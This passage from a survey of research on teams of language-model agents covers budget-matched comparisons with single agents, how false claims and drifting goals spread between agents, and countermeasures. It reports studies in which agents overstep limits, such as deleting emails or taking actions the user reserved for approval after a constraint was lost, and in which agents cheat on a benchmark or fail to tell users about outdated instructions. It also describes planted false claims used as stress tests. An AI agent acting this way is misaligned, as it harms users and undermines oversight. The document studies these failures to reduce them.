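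The models date from 2025 or earlier, and all the agents in a standard team were copies of the same model. Kim and colleagues also tried 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on BrowseComp-Plus. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 points lower than a team of only the stronger model. Kim and colleagues kept the prompts identical throughout, which makes the comparison fair but means no team had instructions tuned to its model.

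The fixed budget probably matters most. The study tests how best to use 4,800 reasoning tokens, which leaves a team little room to coordinate. The first Fermat project used more than a million times as many, far more than one agent could write in a reasonable time. Getting that much work done in time is the main reason to use a team, and a comparison at equal budgets would miss it.

### One agent and many at equal cost

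Several studies from 2026 repeat the comparison with a fixed budget, but they don't all hold the same thing equal, and this affects the result. In a pilot test by Yang and Shi, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Having every agent read the same instructions adds a lot to a team's total if a study counts tokens read as well as tokens written, but nothing if it counts only reasoning tokens. In Kim and colleagues' study, where reasoning tokens were equal, teams with an orchestrator still had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents.

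Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a rule for comparing a team with a single agent without matching their resources exactly. If the team fails to beat a single agent that used no more resources, teamwork did not help. If the team wins, the gain can be credited to teamwork only if the single agent had at least as many resources available. Many published comparisons fail the second condition because they compare a whole team with one answer from one model. With equal resources, the single agent could try repeatedly and take a vote among its answers.

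The difference can be large. Suppose *K* agents answer a question over *T* rounds, and from the second round on each reads the others' latest answers. The number of independent answers one could buy for the same tokens is

*KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

where *r* is the share of tokens in a single answer that the model writes, as opposed to reads. With five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, this comes to 10 + 10 = 20. Comparing such a team with five independent answers gives the single agent a quarter of the team's budget.

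Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed nine published studies. A team had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the single agent could answer several times. On average, teams scored 4.2 points lower than baselines with repeated answers or matched budgets. The nine studies include Kim and colleagues' and one by Tran and Kiela, so the reanalysis does not add nine further confirmations. The paper also reports a new experiment on multiple-choice questions, in which debating agents scored 1.5 points lower than a vote over a single model's answers, using the same number of tokens.

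Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect such results. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in its context, and *M* the messages that a team produces from the same material. Since the messages derive from the context, they can't contain more information about the answer than the context does:

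*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An agent that made perfect use of its context would therefore do at least as well as any agent working from messages about that context. Real models don't make perfect use of their contexts, so a team may help by selecting or organising the material.

Their experiment tested four models (two from Google's Gemini 2.5 family and two open ones) and five team designs on questions that require linking several facts. Each system had a limit on thinking tokens. At 1,000 tokens, single agents answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, compared with 38.8% for debate, the best team design. At 10,000 tokens, the best team design was 0.3 percentage points behind. Teams were clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Single agents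 also used fewer thinking tokens than teams, so the comparison passes the test in *PACE* for ruling out a gain.

Tran and Kiela then tested one of the open models on deliberately damaged context. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% a team working in successive steps was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic did not put the team ahead. These results support the idea that teams help when a single agent can't make good use of its context, though 70% random text is an extreme case, and the test did not include material too long for one context.

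Yang and Shi ran the most direct test of the 45% threshold on newer models, and published their plan before collecting the data. Six small or mid-sized models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, handled customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, while another model played the customer. The team had a database agent, a policy adviser and an orchestrator that talked to the customer. The researchers capped the number of tokens the team could write, based on how many the single agent used. Over about 7,950 conversations, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business and tied in the other. In the main analysis, the team scored 28 points lower on average.

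In two of the combinations, the single agent was weak enough that the threshold predicted a gain, but the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. Without a ceiling, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. That tie occurred at a baseline close to 45%, where the team gained 10 points when a different model played the customer, so these scores are sensitive to the test set-up.

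The team also had a design fault. Its orchestrator planned without seeing the tool descriptions, and about three quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not run the full experiment with it. Some of the 28 points must therefore reflect this particular team and not teams in general. The results are still a good reason to test the 45% rule before applying it to customer service.

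Whether a team does worse than a single agent can depend on the model. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents wrote programs along with proofs that the programs were correct. Splitting the job into subgoals for several agents worked clearly better than a single sequence of steps with Gemini 3, but worse with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The jobs were the same for every model, so how well a task divides can't fully explain when teams do worse.

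Communicating agents also had mixed success in a search for new physics results. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) compares them with isolated agents on two theoretical models of a quantum material. When teams of five had used as many tokens as two isolated agents, their best score was 12.1 on one model, against 1.0 for the isolated agents, and 3.4 against 3.2 on the other. Teams of 18 and 48 were behind their isolated agents at that point. These larger teams eventually scored higher and took less time, but they reached their best results only after using several times as many tokens.

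## How does one agent's mistake become the team's mistake?

Agents that exchange messages can pass on mistakes as easily as findings. Suppose the main tables in the kitchen equipment maker's accounts are in millions of dollars, but a note near the end is in thousands. The note lists income from a new leasing business as 12, meaning $12,000. The revenue worker reads it as $12 million.

The agent may write as it works that the units in the note look odd, but its summary gives only "leasing income: $12 million". The orchestrator forwards the figure to the cash-flow worker, which adds it to the money coming in. The debt worker then calculates from the new total that the company can easily pay its interest. Neither worker has a reason to open the note, because the figure arrived as part of its instructions. When the orchestrator assembles the report, three chapters appear to agree on leasing income,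 but all of them depend on one reading of one line. The buyer reads that the company can afford its loans and raises the offer.

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same mechanism in general terms. Agents treat each other's outputs as premises, reinforce claims by repeating them, and store unverified claims and reuse them later. The finished text may look normal. According to *OrchestraBench* (2026), a task that went to the wrong agent still produces a plausible-looking answer.

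### A simple model of spreading

Suppose each agent that holds a false claim passes it to *k* readers, and each reader adopts it with probability *b* before anyone corrects it. One holder then produces *k* × *b* new holders on average, and each of those does the same. After *t* steps,

average number of new holders = (*k* × *b*)^*t*

The number of new holders grows with each step if *k* × *b* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With three readers and *b* = 0.4, the product is 1.2, so each step produces on average 20% more new holders than the last, and the tenth step produces about six. With *b* = 0.2, the product is 0.6, and the claim reaches an average of 2.5 agents, including the one that made the mistake. When each agent has more readers, *b* must be lower to prevent growth. With ten readers, the number grows if *b* is above 0.1.

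These are averages, and chance matters a lot at the start. Even when the product is 1.2, all three readers reject the claim 22% of the time, and about 56% of errors with this product eventually die out. The rest spread further than the average suggests.

The model assumes an endless supply of new readers, but a team of five soon runs out. It gives each reader one chance to adopt the claim, though an agent that meets the same figure in three chapters may be more likely to accept it. It also treats all claims as equally believable and never lets an agent drop a claim it has adopted. It counts the agents that hold the claim, but the buyer only cares about the report, which a single such agent can spoil if it writes the final version.

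### One false claim in six frameworks

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) develops a fuller model and tests how a false claim spreads through real teams. It defines an "atomic falsehood" as a minimal claim that is wrong by the standards of the task. The claim may contradict an outside reference, such as a tool's output, or be unsupported by the evidence the agent received. An agent has adopted the claim if its output implies the claim or its conclusion depends on it. Mentioning the claim to reject it doesn't count. The team has reached false consensus, or lock-in, when the share of agents holding the claim stays above a set threshold for a set number of rounds.

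In their model, a holder drops the claim with probability δ in each round, and each of its readers adopts it with probability β. Exposure to several holders adds up. If three colleagues hold the claim and β is 0.4, a reader adopts it with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A small error tends to grow if

β × ρ(*A*) > δ

Here ρ(*A*), the spectral radius, measures how well the network of agents supports repeated spreading. It equals *k* if every agent reads from and writes to *k* others. An agent that holds the claim keeps it for 1/δ rounds on average, so this is the earlier rule with repeated chances to pass the claim on.

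For five agents, ρ(*A*) is 4 if every agent writes to every other and 2 if four workers exchange messages with a hub. It is 0 in a one-way chain, where each agent passes its output to the next, so under this condition an error can never take off in a chain. Yet when Xie and colleagues planted a meaningless codeword in teams of five, it reached 92% of the agents in a chain, compared with 98% in the all-to-all team and 100% in the team with a hub. Each agent in a chain passes an error to only one other, but the error can still reach the end. Xie and colleagues describe their condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

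In the main test, the first agent's instructions included a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. The teams had three or four agents and were built with six popular frameworks.

| Arrangement | How the claim spread | Agents holding it at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | One agent at a time | LangChain 89.2%, MetaGPT 100% |
| Hub | To all workers at once, after the hub adopted it | LangGraph 100%, CrewAI 100% |
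| All-to-all | To everyone within three steps | AutoGen 100%, CAMEL 100% |

Several of these teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but it did not reliably stop the claim. Chains can also differ in what each agent sees. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models a chain in which each agent reads the original prompt and everything written since. The last agent may therefore read the same false claim several times, but it can also check the claim against the original prompt.

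The spread was nearly total partly because the researchers put the notice in the system-level instructions, which models generally follow, so the first agent had little reason to doubt it. When they instead inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it hardly ever reached the final result in most settings, though it did in 46.7% of runs with one combination of framework and task. The table is therefore better evidence of how a claim spreads once an agent accepts it than of how often agents accept ordinary mistakes.

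Xie and colleagues also argue that teams become harder to correct as work proceeds. When a correction came at the second step, the team had already produced 1.0 round of output contaminated by the claim, compared with 2.9 rounds at the fourth step and 3.9 at the sixth. This measure counts what the team wrote before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if the agents accepted every correction immediately. It shows that a late correction leaves more work to redo, but not that agents resist it.

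### When the orchestrator is wrong

Xie and colleagues found that in the two frameworks with a hub, CrewAI and LangGraph, an error that began with the hub reached every agent. When the error began with a worker, the spread was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A worker's error can reach the other workers only if the hub adopts it and passes it on, so a careful hub can contain it.

Nothing plays that role for the orchestrator's own mistakes. Suppose it tells every worker that the kitchen equipment maker's financial year ends in December, when it ends in June. All the workers then use the wrong twelve months, and because their chapters match, comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake. *SemaClaw* (2026) notes that an orchestrator's errors reach all the workers below it before anyone can detect them. In a team of peers, each agent would at least have read the buyer's request for itself.

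Researchers disagree about how many failures start with the orchestrator. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes a substantial majority of failures in research, coding, web-browsing and document-search systems to the orchestrator, and only 32.4% to individual workers. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) puts the share due to orchestrators and planners at 18–29%. The studies looked at different systems, and assigning blame also takes judgement. If an orchestrator asks for "underlying profit" and a worker guesses wrongly what that includes, either could be responsible.

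Choosing a stronger model doesn't necessarily solve this. Zhu and colleagues tested models as orchestrators of seven workers on 679 tasks. Models that reason at length did well on isolated tasks but often failed as orchestrators. The researchers attribute this to pressure on the orchestrator's context, which fills up with every worker's results as well as its own reasoning.

### From a false claim to a wrong answer

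Agents can adopt a false claim without ruining the team's answer. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in six kinds of team and compared each run with an unaltered run on the same question. The questions required facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the agents ran on three Qwen models. A factual error in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on the model. An error in the input that all the agents shared lowered it by 16 to 27 points.

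The largest of the three models started with the highest accuracy, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 percentage points when the shared input was wrong. The size of the drop also depended heavily on how the team was arranged. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the all-to-all team, but only from 34% to 28% in a team that sent work back for revision.

So an error in a common source did far more damage in this test than one agent's mistake. But an orchestrator can turn one agent's mistake into an error in a common source, as it does when it copies one worker's incorrect $12 million figure into everyone's instructions.

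Yu and colleagues also measured how strongly each agent passed errors on, and used that measurement to choose one agent to receive extra documents. Compared with no extra documents, this raised accuracy by 19 points on average and used 16% more tokens. Giving the documents to every agent worked better on two of the three models but used nearly twice as many tokens.

Messages can also go wrong in transit. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks while dropping, delaying, cutting or altering some of their messages. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in failure, though this includes tasks the team would have failed anyway.

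About a fifth of the failures with complete records gave no immediate warning. When a handoff of evidence never arrived, the software always detected the failure, but when only part of the content arrived, 76.2% of the failures were silent. In one run, a message arrived without three required pieces of evidence, and the checking agent accepted it. The team's answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the task also required the evidence. Some of these silent failures are therefore less serious than a wrong answer.

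Under these faults, chains succeeded in 3.3% of runs and teams with a supervisor in 3.2%. A chain with a second route, which carried the worker's evidence directly to the agent making the final decision, succeeded in 53.0%. The researchers did not damage the copy on this route, so the result shows the value of a separate route to the evidence, but not that one shape of team is generally safer. Switching to this design rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, whereas switching to a different model rescued at most 4.5%. The protection failed if the fault also reached the second route.

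Being able to look something up again can help in the same way. In 110 runs on administrative tasks, the researchers kept a table returned by a tool from reaching the team. The agents obtained the table later in 82 runs and succeeded in 74 of those. They failed in all 28 runs where they never got it. In the finance report, the debt worker could catch the leasing error if it had the accounts and a reason to open them.

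Language models may also be better than older programs at rejecting bad messages. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) studied Byzantine fault tolerance, a group's ability to reach a sound decision when some members send faulty information. It found that teams of language-model agents were more reliable than teams of traditional agents across several network layouts. An agent that can judge what a message means may have a lower *b* than a program that accepts anything in the right format.

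### The Berkeley taxonomy and the failure to recover

Planted errors don't show what teams get wrong on their own. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), at the University of California, Berkeley, studied this in MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways in which teams fail. They collected traces from seven frameworks and built the categories from what they found in them, without a fixed list at the start. They then had a language model label further traces, after validating its judgements. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares from an earlier version with more than 200 traces:

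| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.77% | Disobeying the task's instructions, repeating steps |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | Not asking for clarification, withholding information |
| Verification | 21.30% | Stopping too early, approving a wrong output |

These shares describe only the early sample, and the collection has since grown to more than 1,600 traces. They are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how likely a team is to fail. The leasing error would fall into at least two of the groups, because the revenue worker withheld its doubt and the orchestrator approved a wrong chapter.

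In two case studies, Cemri and colleagues used the taxonomy to guide redesigns with clearer roles and different orchestration, but concluded that the failures needed more complex solutions. The taxonomy also fits some teams better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries* (2026) points out that the teams originally studied shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of the taxonomy's 14 failure modes, such as losing the conversation history, assume a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

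Later work with the same labels suggests that bad checking is especially common in failed runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied them to agents carrying out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With two other models, the figures were 83% against 43%, and 94% against 50%. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since an agent can wrongly approve an output only if the output is wrong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that produced a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

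Successful teams make mistakes too, but they fail to recover from them less often. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed discussions between agents with 500 successful ones. Of the successful discussions, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Agents failed to recover from an error in 94% of the failed discussions and 37% of the successful ones.

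A discussion that ends with a wrong answer has by definition not recovered, so the difference between 94% and 37% isn't surprising. The equal rate of reasoning errors is more informative, because it means that counting them would hardly separate the good discussions from the bad. Individual errors of reasoning and framing were most common in the first round. Errors of agreement became more common in the second, after the agents had seen each other's answers, which suggests that individual mistakes become group mistakes during the first exchange. The agents mostly ran on open models, some small, so stronger models may recover more often.

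### Stopping false claims between agents

One response is to check messages before other agents read them. Xie and colleagues built software that splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It lets through claims that follow from the record and sends back those that contradict it, along with the conflicting evidence. In "speed" mode it passes on the remaining claims with a warning, in "balanced" mode it looks up those that come from hubs, and in "strict" mode it looks up all of them.

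The researchers tested this on three frameworks by planting false claims, some presented as company policy or urgent security fixes. The table compares the three modes with a setup in which each agent reviews its own messages. A usable result is one that completes the task without the false claim, and the last two columns show the resources used per usable result.

| Safeguard | Runs that kept the claim out | Runs with a usable result | Tokens | Seconds |
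|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

Going from balanced mode to strict mode nearly doubles token use but keeps the claim out of only one more run in a hundred. This makes sense if errors mostly need a hub to spread. Some results are weaker than the averages. With LangGraph, speed mode kept the claim out of only 58.3% of runs when the claim was presented as company policy.

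Blocking was essential. When Xie and colleagues left the checks in place but removed the software's power to hold back or return a claim, the claim stayed out of the final result in only 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no safeguard at all. An existing guardrail that judged and blocked whole messages kept the claim out in 79% of runs but left a usable result in only 11%.

The safeguard also needs a reliable reference to check against. Xie and colleagues used a knowledge base they had built. The buyer's only reference for the company's leasing income is the note that the worker misread. If the software ever recorded $12 million as confirmed, it would accept every repetition of that figure and send back the correct one, $12,000, as an error.

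## How do goals and facts change as work passes between agents?

Drift usually has no clear starting point, unlike the leasing error in the finance report, which began when a worker read thousands as millions. Suppose the buyer writes that nobody may contact the company's suppliers until the buyer has approved a list. The orchestrator tells a worker that supplier contact is subject to approval. The worker's plan lists approval as one of the things to arrange, and a second worker, which receives only the plan, emails the suppliers. Each version reasonably shortens the one before, but the ban has been lost along the way.

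Facts can lose their qualifications in the same way. "Unaudited figures suggest debts of about $40 million" becomes "debts of about $40 million" and then "debts: $40 million". A goal or constraint can weaken across handoffs, as the ban did, or during one agent's long run. A discussion can also drift from its question. Five peers who should be deciding whether the company can pay its debts might spend the last rounds on the wording of their answer.

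### The arithmetic of handoffs

Suppose a constraint survives each handoff with probability *s*, and no later agent recovers it once it is lost. Then

chance of surviving *n* handoffs = *s*^*n*

With *s* = 0.95, the constraint has a 0.95^10, or 60%, chance of surviving ten handoffs. If the buyer sets five constraints and each survives independently of the others, the chance that all five survive is only 8%.

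The losses build up because each agent sees only its predecessor's version of the request. Suppose instead that all ten agents receive the buyer's original request, and each overlooks the ban with probability 0.05. The tenth agent now respects the ban with probability 0.95. The chance that all ten respect it is still 0.60, but one agent's mistake no longer affects the others. An average of 0.5 agents out of ten work without the ban, compared with 2.4 in the chain.

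Passing the original request to every agent adds few tokens if the request is short. A five-page request is about 2,000 tokens, or 0.2% of a million-token context, and ten copies come to 20,000 tokens. Passing on the whole history adds far more. If each agent adds 50,000 tokens, the tenth starts with 450,000, and the team reads 2.25 million tokens of inherited text in total. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a theoretical model of this trade-off, in which a summary leaves things out but a full history makes each later step harder because the context is longer.

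### Facts in chains of agents

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested how texts change when models translate them repeatedly. Longer chains of translations generally distorted the text more, whether the extra steps added languages or models. Making the models' word choice less random and telling them to stay close to the original reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields of work. A model made an edit, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense, and then reversed it in a new session with no memory of the first. A perfect model would restore the original every time. After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost about 25% of the documents' content on average. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% for similarity to the original after two edits and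 71.5% after 20. If it had kept losing the same share, it would have scored 56%, so the damage slowed. Laban and colleagues describe the errors as sparse but severe, so many were probably plain mistakes rather than a gradual loss of nuance. Most models handled Python code without loss, and newer models may do better on the other documents.

Agents also have to pass on things they have worked out for themselves. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested how well they do this with 56 small text games whose rules the agents had to discover. Eight agents played in a chain, each playing once and leaving a note of at most 300 characters for the next. Liu compared the chain with a single agent that played eight times and kept its whole history. For four of the six models, including GPT-6 Astra, the chain's eighth agent did about as well as the single agent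 did on its fourth game. For the other two models, the eighth agent matched the single agent's second or third game.

Liu then varied what agents could see. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average score out of 5 on the ten games where the chain did worst compared with the single agent.

| What the next player receives | What the writer of the note sees | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one game | 1.65 |
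| A 300-character note | The full record of all games so far | 3.47 |
| The full record | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own full history (single agent) | No note | 4.24 |

Most of the loss therefore came from writing summaries of summaries. Choosing the ten worst games exaggerates the effect, but across all 56 games, access to the record still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost.

Correct rules usually carried over from one note to the next. A correct rule in one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes was still correct in the next 89% of the time, while a missing rule appeared in the next note 14% of the time. If these rates stayed constant, the share of rules in the notes would settle at about 56%, close to the 50% that Liu observed. Later agents can recover rules that earlier ones missed, which the simple formula doesn't account for. But when a rule becomes clear only after several games and no agent has seen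 more than one, the clues are lost before any agent can combine them.

A summary can also keep the facts but lose their status. In case studies, *CompAct-Bench* (2026) found that an agent's later work can depend on how certain a claim was, which hypotheses were still open and which checks remained. In the finance report, "unaudited" is such a detail.

### Goals and constraints that weaken

A single agent also hands work to itself. When its context is nearly full, the software typically has the model write a summary, deletes the rest and continues from there, a process called compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary left out 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An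 agent can often tell from its files what it is building, but usually not what the user told it to avoid.

The same researchers ran agents on a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. The tenth summary therefore kept 36% of the rules, whereas about 3% would have remained if every summary had dropped the same proportion of the surviving rules as the first. This is partly because the average combines very different models. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Agents began cheating before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why the cheating started.

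In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but not to delete any until told. It deleted none in 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, when the user wrote something like "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

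*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries* uses the term "scope distortion" for cases where an agent omits, changes or broadens a constraint when it delegates work to another agent. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often teams then overstep, using 600 office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions, such as issuing a payment, for later approval. Nobody tried to trick the agents. Averaged over five models, single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, teams of peers in 0.7% and teams with supervisors in 11.7%. The supervised teams also completed more of the required work.

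The rate rose from 2.7% with one layer of supervisors to 19.8% with three, but the deeper teams did not lose the constraint more often. Even with three layers, 71.9% of the losses occurred at the first handoff, compared with about a third if the constraint were equally likely to be lost at each handoff. According to Xu and colleagues, the extra layers mostly gave agents more opportunities to violate a limit that had already been lost. The worker model also mattered. Teams led by GPT-5.6 Sol lost the constraint in roughly half of tasks with either Sol or the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano as workers, but the Sol workers took reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks and the Nano workers in 24.9%.

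In some studies, researchers cause the instruction to be weakened, so the results show its consequences but not how common it is. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, had models write handoffs under conditions that encouraged them to play down a missing approval, for example by calling it a formality. They simulated their longest chains of handoffs within a single response. They also told the receiving agent that a mere caveat was no obstacle. In one set of these handoffs, that agent chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time, but this rate can't be applied to ordinary teams.

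An agent can also drift from its goal while the original instruction is still in its context. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) found some drift in every agent tested, over runs of more than 100,000 tokens, and linked it to a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The agents managed a simulated share portfolio for profit while messages urged them to favour companies with low emissions. All except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations.

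Many of them did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted and its history was in their context. Some kept drifting in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. All the takeovers began from the same drifting run, and the effect was different in a simulated emergency room. Still, the result complicates Liu's case for passing on the full record, because a history can pass on a predecessor's drift along with its findings.

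### Discussions that move away from the question

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, studied "problem drift" in debates. They scored the group's answer after every round and defined

focus in round *r* = score after round *r* − score after round *r* − 1

A debate has problem drift if its quality falls overall across some stretch of rounds. This can happen even if the group never leaves the subject.

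Three agents running on Llama 3.1 70B debated each question for seven rounds. Drift occurred at some point in 75% to 89% of debates on summarising, paraphrasing and translation, and in 7% to 21% on the other seven tasks. Small changes of wording were enough to lower the score in the writing tasks, whereas drift in the multiple-choice tasks meant switching from a correct answer to a wrong one. On all ten tasks, more answers got worse than got better between the first round and the seventh. Depending on the task, 9% to 45% of drifting debates recovered.

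Eight experts read excerpts from 170 drifting debates and could give each several labels. They marked 60 for lack of progress, 45 for poor feedback and 35 for failing to follow the task, which includes going off topic. So most of these groups agreed early and then kept changing an adequate answer, rather than forgetting the question. In 99% of debates, the agents first agreed within two rounds, but the experiment required them to continue. Stopping at the first agreement would prevent much of the later decline, but it would also prevent the less common improvements.

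A group can also misread the question at the start and never correct itself. Pitre and colleagues found that a wrong framing persisted in 60% of failed discussions and 8% of successful ones.

### Corrections that reach only some agents

Suppose the buyer decides at noon that a loan from the company's founder counts as debt. The orchestrator tells the debt worker, but the cash-flow worker is halfway through its run and still has the morning's instruction in its context, so it leaves out the interest on the loan. Both workers have followed their instructions, but their chapters are now inconsistent.

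*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) compares an agent's context to a computer's cache, a local copy that can become outdated when the original changes. *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (2026) calls the resulting failure a "stale correction", in which one agent reads the plan, another corrects it, and the first acts on the old version. Neither paper establishes how often this happens in ordinary teams. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes a test of mid-run corrections, but it explicitly notifies a single agent of the change, so it doesn't test whether a correction reaches every agent in a team.

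A shared log can help agents keep up with changes. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026), agents posted short summaries with links to their files and added corrections as new entries. Over 720 agent runs on programming tasks, 80.3% of agents later fetched a revised version of a file they had already used, though an agent may still have missed a revision that mattered. Reading the log accounted for 1.7% to 3.7% of the total cost with Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.7% to 17.7% with GPT-6 Astra.

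Another safeguard checks for outdated information just before an agent acts. In an example from *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026), a purchasing agent relies on an old approval, so the software holds back the order and directs the agent to refresh the approval first. On 180 app-based tasks with planted faults, agents succeeded on 122 with this guidance, compared with 89 with a simpler rule-based check that could also hold back actions.

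### Countermeasures

The most direct remedy is a fixed written specification. The buyer puts the goal, exclusions and limits in one file, and every agent receives it word for word. Only the buyer can change the file, and each change gets a new version number, so an agent can check that its copy is current before it acts. In the email experiment, repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 in 100, but some agents still ignored the instruction after it was repeated.

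Software can also enforce the specification. Xu and colleagues had a separate agent turn the user's original request into a rule for each tool, and checked every action against those rules. This reduced reserved actions in all six model configurations and lowered completion by 1.6 percentage points overall. They also tried passing the rules from agent to agent, letting each agent tighten them but not relax them. That eliminated reserved actions, but the rules became so tight that the system blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required.

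A fixed specification can become outdated. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) gave coding agents a file with an old test command. In 19 of 40 runs with that file, a Claude Sonnet model first checked its repair with a command that ran no tests, a result the software can report as a pass. This happened in none of the 40 runs with a corrected file. The agents still fixed the bug nearly every time, but across the study they told the user about the outdated instruction in only 21 of 133 encounters. Someone therefore has to be responsible for keeping the file up to date.

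One agent can extract the constraints from the request and store them in a list separate from the summary. The software attaches this list unchanged to each handoff, and the sender or a checker compares the new instructions with it. Wang and colleagues tested the extraction and attachment steps and found that the separate list kept over 90% of the constraints, while ordinary summaries kept 17% on average.

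The wording of the list also matters. Sun and colleagues restored four details to their weakened handoffs: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it and what to do meanwhile. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, adding only the order to stop reduced them from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing condition left them at 73.4%. An explicit order such as "do not email the suppliers" is therefore safer than a status note such as "approval is outstanding".

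For facts, agents can quote the source and give its location instead of summarising an earlier summary. The debt worker would copy the line containing "unaudited", and whoever writes the next summary would go back to that line. Liu's experiment supports returning to the record, although it did not test quotation. Telling the writer to revise the old note or keep a ledger of confirmed and open points helped little when the writer did not have the record. Allowing a longer note did help. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters increased GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the ten worst games from 1.65 to 3.83.

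Saving the record to a file the agent can open may not be enough. When Salle and colleagues did this with the full earlier context, task scores did not improve. In Liu's version, the software gave the record directly to the writer. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents taking over interrupted work, points out that a full record is informative but can grow without limit, and treats compact notes as a practical compromise.

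A team can also start a fresh agent from stored state. The old agent saves its files, decisions and open questions, and the new one reads these and the original specification, but not the old conversation. *CoAgent* (2026) notes that clearing the context and rereading the current state keeps a handoff consistent, but only if the agents take turns, which gives up the time saved by parallel work. Liu found that new agents with the full record did about as well as an agent that had played every game itself, so changing agents need not hurt performance. A fresh start should also avoid the inherited drift that Menon and colleagues observed, but their experiment did not test this.

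Finally, a separate agent can periodically compare the current work with the original goal and send it back if the two have diverged. The evidence for this is weaker. Becker and colleagues built a judge that compared successive answers for signs of problem drift. It caught 57% of cases, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers used the known right answers to identify bad rounds, repeating those rounds reduced the number of drifting debates from 49 to about 36 out of 373. When they repeated the rounds the judge flagged instead, the average loss of accuracy over seven rounds fell from 4.65 to 2.59 percentage points. Ending the debates after the first round would have avoided that loss.

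## Why do agents contradict or undo each other's work?

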